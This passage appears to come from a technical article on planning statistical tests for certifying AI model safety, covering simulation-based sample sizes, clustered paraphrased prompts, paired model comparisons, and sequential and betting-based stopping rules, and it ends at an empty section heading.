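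Haviari's last objection is that no easily installed package offers the algorithm. That is fair to Wilson and colleagues' own code, but a closely related package, Zimmer and colleagues' mlpwr, has been available for some time. It fits a Gaussian process when there are several numbers to choose, and by default uses only 20% of its runs on the initial spread. Its manual, *A Power Analysis Toolbox to Find Cost-Efficient Study Designs* (2024), lists the same Gaussian-process library that Wilson and colleagues used. For a single number, mlpwr fits a logistic curve, similar to adsasi's probit. Haviari's review of existing packages omits mlpwr. Adsasi's accuracy checks compare it with formulae, so they don't show which of these searches is faster.

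Better evidence on bisection comes from *Adaptive Gaussian Process Search for Simulation-Based Sample Size Estimation*, in which Olaniran, Shamsutdinova and colleagues (2026) tested their package, pmsims, on the related problem of how many patient records researchers need to build a model that predicts illness. They compared bisection, a Gaussian-process search that runs on mlpwr, and a hybrid of the two, repeating each search 100 times to see how much the recommended size varied. The Gaussian process had the best average rank in 11 of 12 settings, and bisection came last or joint last in all 12. In one hard case, with a rare illness and 100 predictors, the standard deviation of the recommended size was 8.2% of its mean under bisection and 1.5% under the Gaussian process.

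These methods are most useful when each run is slow. Wilson and colleagues' sample-size search for a pilot trial with patients, therapists and doctors took 2 hours and 36 minutes because the program had to fit complicated regressions in every run. Drawing 628 labels and counting the failures takes almost no time, so a developer with a plan that simple could simulate every sample size from 300 to 1,000.

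### When a larger test has less power

All these searches work best if power rises with the sample size, and adsasi builds that assumption into its curve. The assumption is false in certification because the number of allowed failures is a whole number, so it stays the same over a long range of sample sizes and then jumps. Between jumps, each extra prompt gives the model another chance to fail, and power falls.

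A graph of power against sample size has a sawtooth shape. In the running example, the false-pass limit allows only one failure from 473 to 627 prompts. Over that range, the 154 extra prompts give a model with a 0.2% failure rate more chances to fail, so its chance of passing drops from 76% to 64%. At 628 prompts, the limit allows a second failure and the chance of passing rises to 87%. Power then declines to 79.8% at 772 prompts, slightly below the developer's target, and jumps to 93% at 773.

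| Prompts | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 473 | 1 | 76% |
| 627 | 1 | 64% |
| 628 | 2 | 87% |
| 772 | 2 | 80% |
| 773 | 3 | 93% |

Power that doesn't rise steadily with sample size can mislead a search even without Monte Carlo error. Suppose the developer accepts 75% power and runs a bisection between 300 and 900 prompts, using exact calculations. The middle size, 600, has a power of 66%, so the program discards everything below it and ends up at 628, although 473 prompts would have been enough. Olaniran and colleagues warn that their automatic choice of starting range may fail if performance doesn't rise steadily with sample size, and they recommend setting the range by hand. But here the bisection missed 473 even though the starting range included it.

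A smooth curve can't follow the sawtooth in power, so it may return a sample size just short of a jump. Adsasi's answer in the two-arm trial was 3% too small, which reduced power by less than a percentage point. But an answer 3% below 628 prompts is 609, where power is only 66%.

The remedy is to search over the number of allowed failures, as the developer did with the binomial rules, and compare power only at the smallest adequate sample size for each number. Power rises steadily across those sizes. If the design is too complicated for exact rules, the program can simulate every size and plot the results. When the prompts are independent, a single set of runs is enough. The program draws 1,000 artificial answers per run and applies the rule for each *n* to the first *n* answers.

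Plotting every size also helps if the real test might end up slightly larger or smaller than planned. A developer who planned for 628 prompts and discarded one as a duplicate could allow only one failure instead of two, and the chance of certifying a good model would fall by 22 percentage points. Writing a few spare prompts beforehand would be sensible.

### Simulating models that should fail

A simulation of power can't measure the rate of false passes, because every artificial model in it is safe. To estimate that rate, the developer has to run the program again with the true failure rate set at the threshold. If the plan is fixed and the answers are independent, the developer doesn't need to try higher rates such as 2% or 5%, because a model that fails more often passes less often. In its draft, the FDA asks for arguments of this kind to show that the chosen scenarios are close enough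 together to give reliable estimates.

The other assumptions have no such shortcut. A model's 1% failure rate could be spread evenly over all requests, or concentrated in a few requests or a single language. The developer's definition treats these models as equally unsafe, but their chances of passing the same test can be very different, as the rise from 5% to 21% with paraphrases showed. The simulation therefore has to cover a range of failure patterns at the threshold rate, and the relevant false-pass rate is the highest among them.

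Statisticians call such features nuisance parameters, meaning unknown quantities that affect the error rates but aren't the subject of the study. The draft points out that simulating every possible combination of them is impossible "even in the simplest trial designs". It concludes that designs relying on simulation to establish their type I error rate carry extra uncertainty and need extra justification. This is a serious limitation for certification, where the limit on false passes is the main promise to the public. If an exact rule is available, even a somewhat wasteful one, the developer should probably use it to control false passes and use simulation only to estimate power.

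Monte Carlo error is also a bigger problem here. With two failures allowed, the exact chance of a false pass is 5.02% at 627 prompts and 4.98% at 628. A simulation with 100,000 runs is too small to distinguish these rates, and confirming that the rate at 628 prompts is below 5% would take about four million runs. Trying many scenarios makes the problem worse, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If the true false-pass rate were exactly 5% in each of 50 scenarios, the highest estimate would average about 6.5% with 1,000 independent runs per scenario, and about 5.2% with 100,000. A developer might then reject a good plan or dismiss a real excess as noise. Leaving some margin avoids both mistakes. If the developer designs the test for a 4.5% false-pass rate, for example, 100,000 runs are plenty to show that the rate is below 5%.

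### Planning and reporting the simulation

Lee and colleagues wrote their tutorial partly because earlier guidance dealt mainly with simulations that compare statistical methods, and gave little help in specifying how to generate the artificial data. Their framework for planning a simulation, OCTAVE, separates the trial design, the analysis and what they call underlying factors. These factors influence the trial, but the researchers can't change them and don't know their true values at the planning stage. A test case fixes every detail of one scenario so that the program can generate data from it.

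The distinction is useful in AI evaluation because developers control more than people who run clinical trials do. The number of prompts and the pass rule are design choices, and the model's true failure rate is an underlying factor. The grader's error rate is an underlying factor if the developer must use a particular grader. But if the developer can pay for a second opinion on each flagged answer, whether to do so is a design choice, and the developer should simulate the evaluation with and without it.

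E20 is more specific about what the report should contain. The report should state the questions that the simulation should answer, the designs and analyses compared, and the evidence behind the assumptions. Researchers have to justify the range of scenarios and the number of runs, and supply any custom code with instructions and the starting seed, which lets others reproduce the same random draws. One of the designs should be a benchmark with well-understood properties, which for the developer would be the 628-prompt binomial test. The operating characteristics should generally include false positives, power, expected sample size, and the bias and error of the estimates.

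The draft also calls for descriptions of a few simulated trials from start to finish. In the running example, these could include a trial with two failures that ends in a certificate and one with three failures that doesn't. These descriptions would let a manager or regulator who can't follow the code see what the rule does and object to it before the real results arrive.

Those requests come from a draft that may still change. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, endorsed it for public comment in June 2025. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies objected to having to justify their choice of an adaptive design, because they thought this demanded more effort than a conventional design does. ICH has since completed other guidelines. Swissmedic's *Meeting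 of the International Council for Harmonisation* records the adoption of an annex on good clinical practice, and RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026) reports a final text on how long drugs keep, published on 26 November 2026. Neither announcement concerns E20, so the 2025 version is best treated as a draft.

Even when the code is published, Wilson and colleagues expect a reviewer to find it harder to understand the program and check that it represents the intended study than to rerun it. The problem would be worse in AI safety, where the developer who writes the simulation also wants the model to pass. A program might have dozens more places for a favourable assumption than a formula with three inputs, such as how alike the paraphrases are or how often the grader misses a failure. A small change to one of these assumptions could shrink the test by hundreds of prompts.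 An outside reviewer should therefore be able to change the assumptions and rerun the program, as well as read the results.

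## When prompts and answers are not independent

A reviewer would want to vary the assumption about how similar the paraphrases are. Depending on that assumption, the developer's simplest test, which certifies a model only if it never fails, might need 300 prompts or more than 1,000.

### Where the dependence comes from

Dependence arises when prompts share a template or paraphrase one another, and when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly. Prompts on one topic can also succeed or fail together, for example because safety training covered explosives well and poisons badly. (Correlation between whole categories of harm is a separate problem, which arises when one study tests several categories.) Two models given the same prompts tend to fail on the same ones, and this dependence makes a comparison between them more precise.

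The usual measure of dependence is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which runs from 0 for unrelated outcomes to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the overall failure rate, *p*, is 1% and paraphrases of one request have a correlation of 0.1. If one paraphrase fails, the chance that another also fails is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), or 10.9%. So even a small correlation can make rare failures cluster strongly.

Correlations between repeated answers are often much higher than 0.1. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested how readily four chatbots flatter users, and submitted every prompt three times through each consumer interface. All three results agreed in 91.4% of cases on whether the model had sided with both parties to the same conflict, and in 66.5% on whether it had softened its criticism. If *p* is the rate of the behavior and ρ is the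 correlation between results, the chance that all three agree is 1 − 3*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ). Using the published rates for *p* gives average correlations of about 0.87 and 0.43.

### The design effect, and whether to buy prompts or repeats

If a test has clusters of *m* answers each, the variance of the observed failure rate is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

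called the design effect. Dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size. Kaur calculates that clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 1.9, and clusters of 25 have one of 3.4, which leaves a test with about 29% of its apparent size. Chandrahas cites earlier work by Evan Miller in which standard errors that allow for clustering were sometimes more than three times the naive ones. A threefold difference in standard errors is a ninefold difference in the number of answers needed.

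For *K* unrelated prompts with *m* generations each, the variance of the observed failure rate is

*p*(1 − *p*) × [ρ/*K* + (1 − ρ)/(*Km*)].

Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term. The effective sample size can't exceed *K*/ρ however many answers the evaluator samples, so with a correlation of 0.5, eight prompts are never worth more than 16 independent answers. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, drew 50 answers to each of eight prompts to test whether training on narrow bad advice makes a model misbehave more widely. At that correlation, the 400 answers would be worth about 15.7 independent ones. Nadaf treats the prompt as the unit of inference, which avoids the mistake of counting all 400 answers as independent.

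If prompts and answers cost the same to produce, adding a new prompt is always better than sampling another answer to an old one. But writing a prompt takes human effort, while another answer costs very little. If a prompt costs *r* times as much to write as an answer costs to sample and grade, the best number of answers per prompt is √(*r*(1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With *r* at 100, that gives 30 answers at a correlation of 0.1, 10 at 0.5 and about 4 at 0.87. A developer whose model's answers to the same prompt nearly always get the same verdict should therefore sample only a few answers per prompt.

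The right balance between adding new questions and repeating old ones can differ between two tests with the same average score. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the statistical guidance in AI 800-3, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models scored roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their scores varied more between questions. The pattern was reversed on a task about logical validity. An evaluator with money for more answers would do better to add new questions to the table task and repeat existing ones on the logic task.

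### Simulating clustered answers

The beta-binomial model is the simplest way to generate clustered failures. For each family of paraphrases, the program draws a failure rate from a beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1. It then draws the number of failures from a binomial distribution with that rate. To get an average rate *p* and a correlation ρ, the developer sets the two parameters of the beta distribution to *p*(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

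```
for each family of 10 prompts:
    rate     = draw from Beta(0.09, 8.91)     # average 1%, correlation 0.1
    failures = draw from Binomial(10, rate)
```

With these values, half of all families have a failure rate below 0.004%, while a few fail often enough to bring the average up to 1%. That seems a reasonable description of a model that refuses nearly everything but has a few weak spots. The same code works for repeated generations if each "family" is one prompt. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses mixtures of beta distributions when one is not flexible enough. On a science benchmark with 3,600 questions and five answers to each, its selection rule chose a single beta distribution for every model tested.

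Real test sets often have several layers of dependence, such as multiple wordings of each request and multiple requests on each topic. A mixed-effects logistic model can represent them all. It works on the log-odds scale, where a probability *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The program starts from a baseline, adds a random shift for each topic and each request, and converts the total back into a probability.

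```
for each topic:
    t = draw from Normal(0, topic_spread)
    for each request in the topic:
        u    = draw from Normal(0, request_spread)
        rate = 1 / (1 + exp(-(baseline + t + u)))
        draw each answer as a failure with probability rate
```

The statistical model extends easily to other sources of variation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a version with shifts for the task, the AI model, the scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and some of their combinations, using 29,923 results on 1,117 tasks. A developer could run a simulation with shift sizes taken from a fit like this.

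To measure false passes at the 1% threshold, the developer should adjust the simulation's baseline until the average failure rate is 1%. Setting the baseline to the log-odds of 1% is an easy mistake that makes the average too high. If requests have a spread of one unit, the average is about 1.6%, because the upward shifts raise the rate by more than the downward shifts lower it. The simulation would then report too few false passes, because it would be using a more dangerous model than intended.

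The correlation quoted for a mixed model also differs from the ρ in the design effect, because it is measured on the log-odds scale and ρ is measured between actual outcomes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives the usual formula for the log-odds correlation, σ²/(σ² + π²/3), where σ² is the variance of the shifts and π²/3 is the conventional variance of the remaining noise. A log-odds correlation of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.08 between actual outcomes if half the answers fail, but only about 0.004 if 1% do. Using the log-odds correlation in the design effect would therefore greatly exaggerate the dependence when failures are rare.

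### How many paraphrases certify a model

Suppose the developer's ransomware prompts come in families of ten paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each family and none between families. If the model's failure rate is 1%, the beta-binomial model gives the chance of no failures in a family as the product of (8.91 + *i*)/(9 + *i*) for *i* from 0 to 9, which is 93.2%. For ten independent prompts, the chance is 90.4%. A model with a 1% failure rate would therefore get through thirty families, or 300 prompts, without a failure 12.2% of the time, more than twice the 5% limit. The developer needs 43 families without a failure, or 430 prompts, to reduce the chance of a false pass to 4.9%.

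The design-effect shortcut gives a different answer. It multiplies the 299 independent prompts by 1.9 to get 568. Kaur calls this substitution a rough heuristic, because the design effect corrects a variance, while a clean run depends on the chance of zero failures. Clustering affects the two differently. A family with five failures adds a great deal to the variance, but a single failure is enough to prevent a clean run. With a correlation of 0.1, 6.8% of families contain at least one failure, and those families average 1.47 failures each. With independent prompts, 9.6% would contain at least one, averaging 1.05. Only the drop in the share of families with failures makes a clean run more likely, but the shortcut also adds prompts to account for the rise in failures per family.

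In this case the shortcut is safe, but it gives more families than necessary (57 after rounding up, instead of 43). The 57-family test would pass a model with a true failure rate of 1% only 1.8% of the time. If failures are equally correlated in both models, it would pass a model with a true failure rate of 0.2% only 45% of the time, compared with 55% for the 43-family test.

The beta distribution is an assumption. For a given average rate and correlation, a run with no failures is most likely if some families never fail and all the rest share one failure rate. The test size calculated for that case is therefore the largest that any distribution of rates across families could require.

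| Correlation within families of ten | Prompts needed, beta-binomial | Prompts needed, worst distribution of family rates | Design-effect shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 370 | 380 | 434 |
| 0.1 | 430 | 470 | 568 |
| 0.2 | 560 | 680 | 837 |
| 0.5 | 1,030 | 1,500 | 1,645 |

None of these tests allows any failures. A developer who knows the correlation but not the distribution could use the worst-case column. At a correlation of 0.1, this adds only 40 prompts.

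Paraphrases still help, and a language model can write them. At a correlation of 0.1, 43 requests in ten wordings each provide the same protection as 299 unrelated requests. Even at 0.5, 103 requests in ten wordings each are enough.

Clustering also weakens the developer's 628-prompt test, which allows two failures. If 630 prompts come in 63 families with a correlation of 0.1, a model with a 1% failure rate passes 12.0% of the time. With two failures still allowed, the test needs 81 families to restore the 5% limit, but then a model with a 0.2% failure rate passes only 76% of the time. The smallest design that meets both of the developer's targets has 97 families and allows three failures. It uses 970 prompts, about half again as many as the original plan, and passes the 0.2% model 82% of the time.

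### Giving two models the same prompts

When two models are compared, the variance of the difference between their failure rates is lower if they tend to fail on the same prompts. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power took 3,679 prompts per model when each model had its own sample. If both models answer the same prompts, and the new one fails only where the old one also did, the same formula gives 1,231. If only half of the new model's failures are on prompts that the old one also failed, the number is 2,467. If the models' failures are unrelated, using the same prompts does not reduce the number of answers needed, but the developer has to write only one set of prompts.

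This is because prompts on which both models fail, or both refuse, cancel out of the difference. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. Chandrahas includes it in evalci, in an exact version for when disagreements are few. That version matters here because 1,231 prompts would produce only about six disagreements even in the most favourable case. Reaching 80% power with the exact test requires about 1,340 prompts.

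The power simulation in evalci lets the user set the share of items on which the two results are linked, but Chandrahas calls this setting a simplification and its results only indicative. A developer with results for two earlier versions of a model could instead count how often both versions failed on the same prompt, and use that figure.

Pairing doesn't make repeated answers independent, however. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, gave each model the same code-editing tasks with two formats of feedback and analysed the differences. Differences in correctness within a task were still correlated, with coefficients from 0.11 to 0.95 across models.

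### Studies that had to choose what to count

A measured rate of harm can depend heavily on whether prompts or responses are counted. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts. As Kaur points out, the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, so it had scored 1,640 responses while the numerator counted prompts. As a rate per prompt, the result is informative, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. If a prompt counted as a case whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the total, so the rate could be above or below a 1% threshold. The card mentions that the model went wrong in about half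 of its responses to one of the four prompts, so for that prompt at least, the number was neither one nor five.

Lamberti's coding study started with a pilot of 42 pairs of runs. A standard formula, which treated the pairs as independent, then gave a minimum of 55 pairs per model to detect the difference in average score, and 92 runs per format for correctness. Lamberti ran 13 repeats of 36 tasks, or 468 pairs per model. But for the length of Claude Sonnet's answers, the correlation within a task was 0.78, so the 468 pairs carried about as much information as 45 independent ones. Unlimited repeats of the same 36 tasks would have raised this only to 46. The final analysis uses the task as its unit, and Lamberti acknowledges choosing the number of tasks without a calculation. The tasks were also somewhat related, since they came from a small set of templates and only 26 of the 129 feedback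 comments were distinct.

Despite the planning error, correctness differences of 9 to 31 points showed up clearly in four of the five models that Lamberti ran locally. The error did matter for the model with the most strongly correlated results, where the study could reliably detect only differences of 21 points or more. More repeats would barely have lowered that threshold.

Pooling can also make a plan look stronger than it is. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) found this for audits of the brands that chatbots recommend. When each simulated test combined eight prompts and three models, three runs per prompt gave at least 80% power to detect a large effect. But many audits test one prompt on one model. In a simulation of that design, five runs per condition gave 15% to 19% power with a standard rank test, and reaching 80% took 15 to 25 runs. Żatuchin therefore describes the pooled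 figures as an upper bound. An AI developer would have the same problem if it planned a test on all misuse requests together and then drew conclusions about ransomware alone.

The paper also shows how simulated data can be mistaken for real data. Its first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, based on variances that came from a synthetic data generator in the analysis notebook. A later step in the notebook had replaced the real study files with the generator's output. Żatuchin has since withdrawn the recommendations and recalculated the variances from the real data.

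In the sycophancy study, ignoring dependence at the planning stage probably did little damage. Klem and Peters calculated that they needed 796 observations per condition to detect a difference between 50% and 57%, assuming independence, and treated the figure only as an approximate benchmark. They then used 1,000 different prompts and gave the same ones to every model and access mode, so the study's real power was probably higher than planned. They analysed the results with generalised estimating equations, which base the standard errors on the variation between prompts, so the three repeats in the consumer interfaces don't count as three separate prompts. At the correlations implied by their agreement rates, three answers carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones for the moral verdicts and 1.6 for softened criticism.

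### When the correlation is unknown

All these calculations depend on the correlation, which the developer doesn't know before the test. A small pilot of the new model may not help. If the model's true failure rate is 0.2%, a pilot of 43 families has a 55% chance of containing no failures, in which case it gives no information about how failures cluster.

The developer could run the pilot on an older model, or on the new one without its usual system prompt, since both should fail more often. But the result is hard to carry over to a safer model. Suppose the pilot model fails on half the requests, with a correlation of 0.08 between paraphrases. A developer who uses a beta-binomial model and keeps the correlation fixed would also plan for 0.08 at the 1% threshold. A mixed-effects model with the same spread between requests would give 0.004, so the paraphrases would look almost independent.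 The better estimate depends on how the AI model became safer. If training somewhat lowered the failure rate on every request, the mixed-effects estimate is a good guide. If it fixed most requests completely and left a few untouched, failures could be even more concentrated than before. This second case seems plausible enough that a developer shouldn't rely on the lower figure.

A pilot also needs enough different prompts. Żatuchin recommends using a pilot to estimate the variation within and between prompts, then setting the number of runs from their ratio. Across 250 different questions put to three models, differences between the question-and-model combinations accounted for 83.8% of the variance in the logarithm of the number of brands named, and one run per question was enough to tell the combinations apart reliably. With five versions of one question put to one model, differences between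 the versions accounted for only 6.7% of the variance, and the same rule gave 56 runs, with a 95% interval that started at 19 and had no upper limit. Five prompts are too few to show how much prompts differ. The contrast between the results also means that a correlation measured on one mix of prompts may be wrong for another.

Given enough prompts, a few answers to each can be informative. Tironi and colleagues fitted their beta models to five answers per question and predicted the chance that 60 answers would all be correct, along with a related measure of success across repeated attempts. On the 3,600-question benchmark, the average error was 1.42 percentage points, against 13.65 for a simpler estimate that treated each question's observed success rate as its true rate. On sets of 30 mathematics problems, the errors were 4.84 and 12.90 points. If a harmless answer counts as a success, the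 same calculation predicts how often a model would stay harmless through 60 attempts at one request. The simpler estimate overstates that chance, because it assigns a failure rate of zero to any prompt with no failures in five answers. But these tests all used reasoning questions, where errors are far more common than misuse failures in a well-defended model. The beta models also assume that the answers to a prompt are independent once its failure rate is fixed, and that the prompts themselves are unrelated.

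Government bodies have mostly given advice on analysing dependent results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full text of AI 800-3, applies mixed-effects models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST reports that the mixed-effects models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. The UK AI Security Institute offers a software package, described in *HiBayES*, that fits similar models by Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior distribution for each unknown.

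The main alternative to such models is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole prompts or tasks instead of single answers. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares the two and finds that the bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. In a test of AI agents, the Bayesian models' estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. Neither method works well for certification when a test has no failures. The bootstrap interval again has zero width, and the Bayesian interval looks sensible but depends heavily on the priors for the failure rate and the correlation. A developer who plans to use a Bayesian model should simulate it at the 1% threshold, under several correlations, and check how often it leads to certification.

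In practice, the best reply to the objection is to consider a range of correlations and plan for the largest that seems credible. If the developer thinks the correlation between paraphrases could be from 0.05 to 0.2, the zero-failure test needs 560 prompts under the beta-binomial model, or 680 to cover any distribution of family rates. A developer who finds this too many prompts can write more requests with fewer wordings each, which reduces the effect of the correlation. With one wording per request, correlation within families no longer affects the test, though shared topics could still cause some dependence.

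Others can check the value a developer planned with only if the results include enough detail. Kaur asks evaluators to report the number of generations per prompt, the correlation and the effective sample size, along with an interval from a model that allows for clustering. Calculating the interval by putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial formula is not a substitute, because that formula is for a whole number of independent trials. Kaur reviewed nine published documents from AI developers and found that none reported how the answers depended on one another.

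## Stopping early and choosing the next test from earlier results

The plans so far fix the prompts and their number before the model answers anything. A developer who looks at the results during the test can use them to decide when to stop and which prompt to send next. A careless stopping rule lets more unsafe models pass. Choosing prompts based on earlier results changes what the observed failure rate measures, because prompts picked for their difficulty don't represent the pool they came from.

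### Repeated looks

If researchers test their data at the 5% level five times, at even intervals as the data accumulate, and stop at the first significant result, they have about a 14% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist. The chance would be about 23% if the five tests were independent, but each test reuses the earlier data. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports that McPherson put the figure at nearly 20% for ten tests, and that using a 1.07% level for each of them brings it back to 5%. Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives 26.1% for a website experiment tested after every observation.

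In the running example, checking the results after 299, 473 and 628 prompts raised the chance of a false pass from 5% to 9.3%. Two more checks, at 773 prompts with three failures allowed and at 913 with four, would raise it to 11.8%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test for long enough is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

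Early stopping also distorts the estimated failure rate. Suppose a tester sends prompts until the model fails once, then estimates the failure rate as one divided by the number of prompts. If the true rate is *p*, this estimate averages *p* ln(1/*p*)/(1 − *p*), which is 4.7% for a model that fails 1% of the time. The average is high because early failures produce large estimates, such as 20% for a failure on the fifth prompt. A tester who instead waits for *r* failures, with *r* at least 2, can remove the bias by dividing *r* − 1 by one less than the number of prompts.

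Stopping on good news, by contrast, makes the product look better than it is. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulates a drug trial with ten looks at the data and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The estimated effect averaged 0.53 in the trials that reached significance and 0.45 across all trials. In its draft E20 guideline, the FDA therefore wants researchers to plan estimates and confidence intervals that allow for the interim looks.

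### A few planned looks

Trial statisticians usually handle repeated looks at the data with a group-sequential design, which fixes a few interim analyses in advance and sets a stricter significance threshold for each. With five looks, the Pocock rule uses a threshold of 0.0158 every time. The O'Brien–Fleming rule makes it very hard to stop early, with a threshold of 0.000005 at the first look, but uses 0.0417 at the last, close to the usual 0.05. The simpler Haybittle–Peto rule uses 0.001 at the first four looks and 0.05 at the last, and controls the overall error rate only approximately.

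These designs raise the maximum sample size and usually lower the average. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports that, with three looks and 90% power, a Pocock design can need 15% more patients than a trial with a single analysis, but averages 28% fewer if the drug works as well as assumed. The corresponding figures for O'Brien–Fleming are 1.6% more and 20% fewer. The choice between them can determine whether a trial stops early. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* re-analysed a multiple myeloma treatment trial under both rules. The O'Brien–Fleming version needed 702 patients and would have continued past both interim looks. The Pocock version needed 838 and would have stopped at the second look because success had become unlikely.

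The looks don't have to happen at exact points. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes alpha-spending functions, which set each threshold according to how much of the planned data has arrived. A developer using one of these functions could postpone a look if its graders fell behind schedule.

For the running example, exact binomial calculations give a plan with three points at which the model can pass. The developer certifies the model after 368 prompts if there are no failures, after 555 if there is at most one, or after 720 if there are at most two, and ends the test at the third failure. A model with a 1% failure rate passes 4.9% of the time, and one with a 0.2% rate passes 85% of the time. Testing the safer model takes 474 prompts on average.

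Even the fixed 628-prompt plan can stop at the third failure, because the model can no longer be certified after that. Stopping there doesn't change the plan's error rates, and the test then takes an average of 294 prompts for a model with a failure rate at the 1% threshold.

### Wald's test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, updates a score after every observation. Here, the score measures how much better a failure rate of 0.2% explains the data than a rate of 1%. Each harmless answer adds ln(0.998/0.99), or 0.00805, to the score, and each failure adds ln(0.002/0.01), or −1.609. Under Wald's formulae, with a 5% target for false passes and 80% for power, the developer certifies the model when the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 and stops without a certificate when it falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56.

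A model therefore passes after 345 harmless answers in a row, and each failure adds about 200 to the number required. A failure among the first seven prompts ends the test immediately, because the score hasn't risen far enough to absorb it.

Wald's approximation gives an average test length of about 400 prompts for the 0.2% model and 165 for the 1% model. It assumes that the score stops exactly on a limit, but a single failure can take the score far below the lower limit. An exact calculation gives averages of 465 and 240 prompts. The safer model also passes 89% of the time instead of 80%, and the chance of a false pass is 5.5%, slightly over the developer's maximum.

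*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes using Wald's test to check whether an AI agent's performance has dropped after an update. In its example, a fixed test needs about 109 trials to detect a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%. The paper says Wald's test needs an average of 52 trials if the agent is unchanged and 34 if it has got worse, which is 69% fewer than the fixed test. But Wald's approximation gives about 54 trials in both cases, so the reduction is closer to half.

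Manufacturers used the test for quality control during the Second World War, but it never became common in clinical trials. The test ends with probability 1, though no fixed number of prompts is sure to be enough. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that the test is uncommon in trials because it continues indefinitely when the truth lies between the two hypotheses, which is incorrect. For a model with a 0.5% failure rate, the test averages 464 prompts, passes the model 43% of the time, and runs beyond 948 prompts in about 8% of cases. This variation makes it harder to book graders in advance.

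The developer must also stop at the lower limit. Continuing past it in the hope of a recovery would raise the chance of a false pass to about 6.2%. For clinical trials, the FDA's draft generally recommends non-binding rules for abandoning a hopeless study, so that researchers can continue without raising the error rate.

### Testing by betting

An anytime-valid test needs no planned stopping point. A developer can build one by treating the evaluation as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the model is unsafe. The developer starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 0.998/0.99 (about 1.008) after each harmless answer and by 0.002/0.01 (0.2) after each failure. The model is certified if the wealth ever reaches 20.

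If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, so the game is fair. At higher failure rates the developer loses money on average. Someone who starts a fair game with 1 and never goes into debt can't expect to end with more than 1, whatever rule they use to stop. Their chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, because otherwise they could stop there and their expected wealth would exceed 1. More generally, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. The multipliers are the same likelihood ratios as in Wald's test, but the higher target and the lack of a lower limit make the guarantee hold exactly.

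Statisticians call this kind of wealth process an e-process. The zero-failure rule is an extreme case, in which the developer bets all the wealth on each answer being harmless. Each harmless answer then multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99, so it passes 20 after 299 prompts, but a single failure reduces it to zero. The more cautious bet needs 373 harmless answers in a row to reach 20, but it can recover from a failure. If the developer stops after 775 prompts, which is just enough for a model with two failures to reach 20, the plans compare as follows.

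| Plan | Most prompts | False passes at a 1% rate | Passes at a 0.2% rate | Average prompts at 0.2% | Average prompts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, ended at the third failure | 628 | 5.0% | 87% | 603 | 294 |
| Three planned looks | 720 | 4.9% | 85% | 474 | 289 |
| Wald's test | no limit | 5.5% | 89% | 465 | 240 |
| Betting, ended at 775 prompts or the third failure | 775 | 4.1% | 83% | 491 | 290 |

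The betting test is more flexible than the three-look plan, but it needs a somewhat higher maximum number of prompts and passes the safe model slightly less often. A developer with three failures after 775 prompts can continue to 976 without having planned to. This raises the safe model's overall chance of passing to 90%, and the 5% limit still holds. However, the developer has to continue with the wealth left from the earlier prompts, because abandoning a bad run and restarting with a wealth of 1 is a second attempt, with its own chance of a false pass.

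How quickly the test finishes depends on the bet. Betting on a 0.2% failure rate works poorly if the true rate is 0.5%, because the wealth then tends to drift slightly downward. The developer can hedge by putting half the money on each rate, but a clean pass then requires 429 harmless answers instead of 373. Zhou and colleagues let the bet depend on the results so far. The guarantee still holds as long as the bettor fixes each bet before seeing the next answer.

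### Clustered prompts and what remains to simulate

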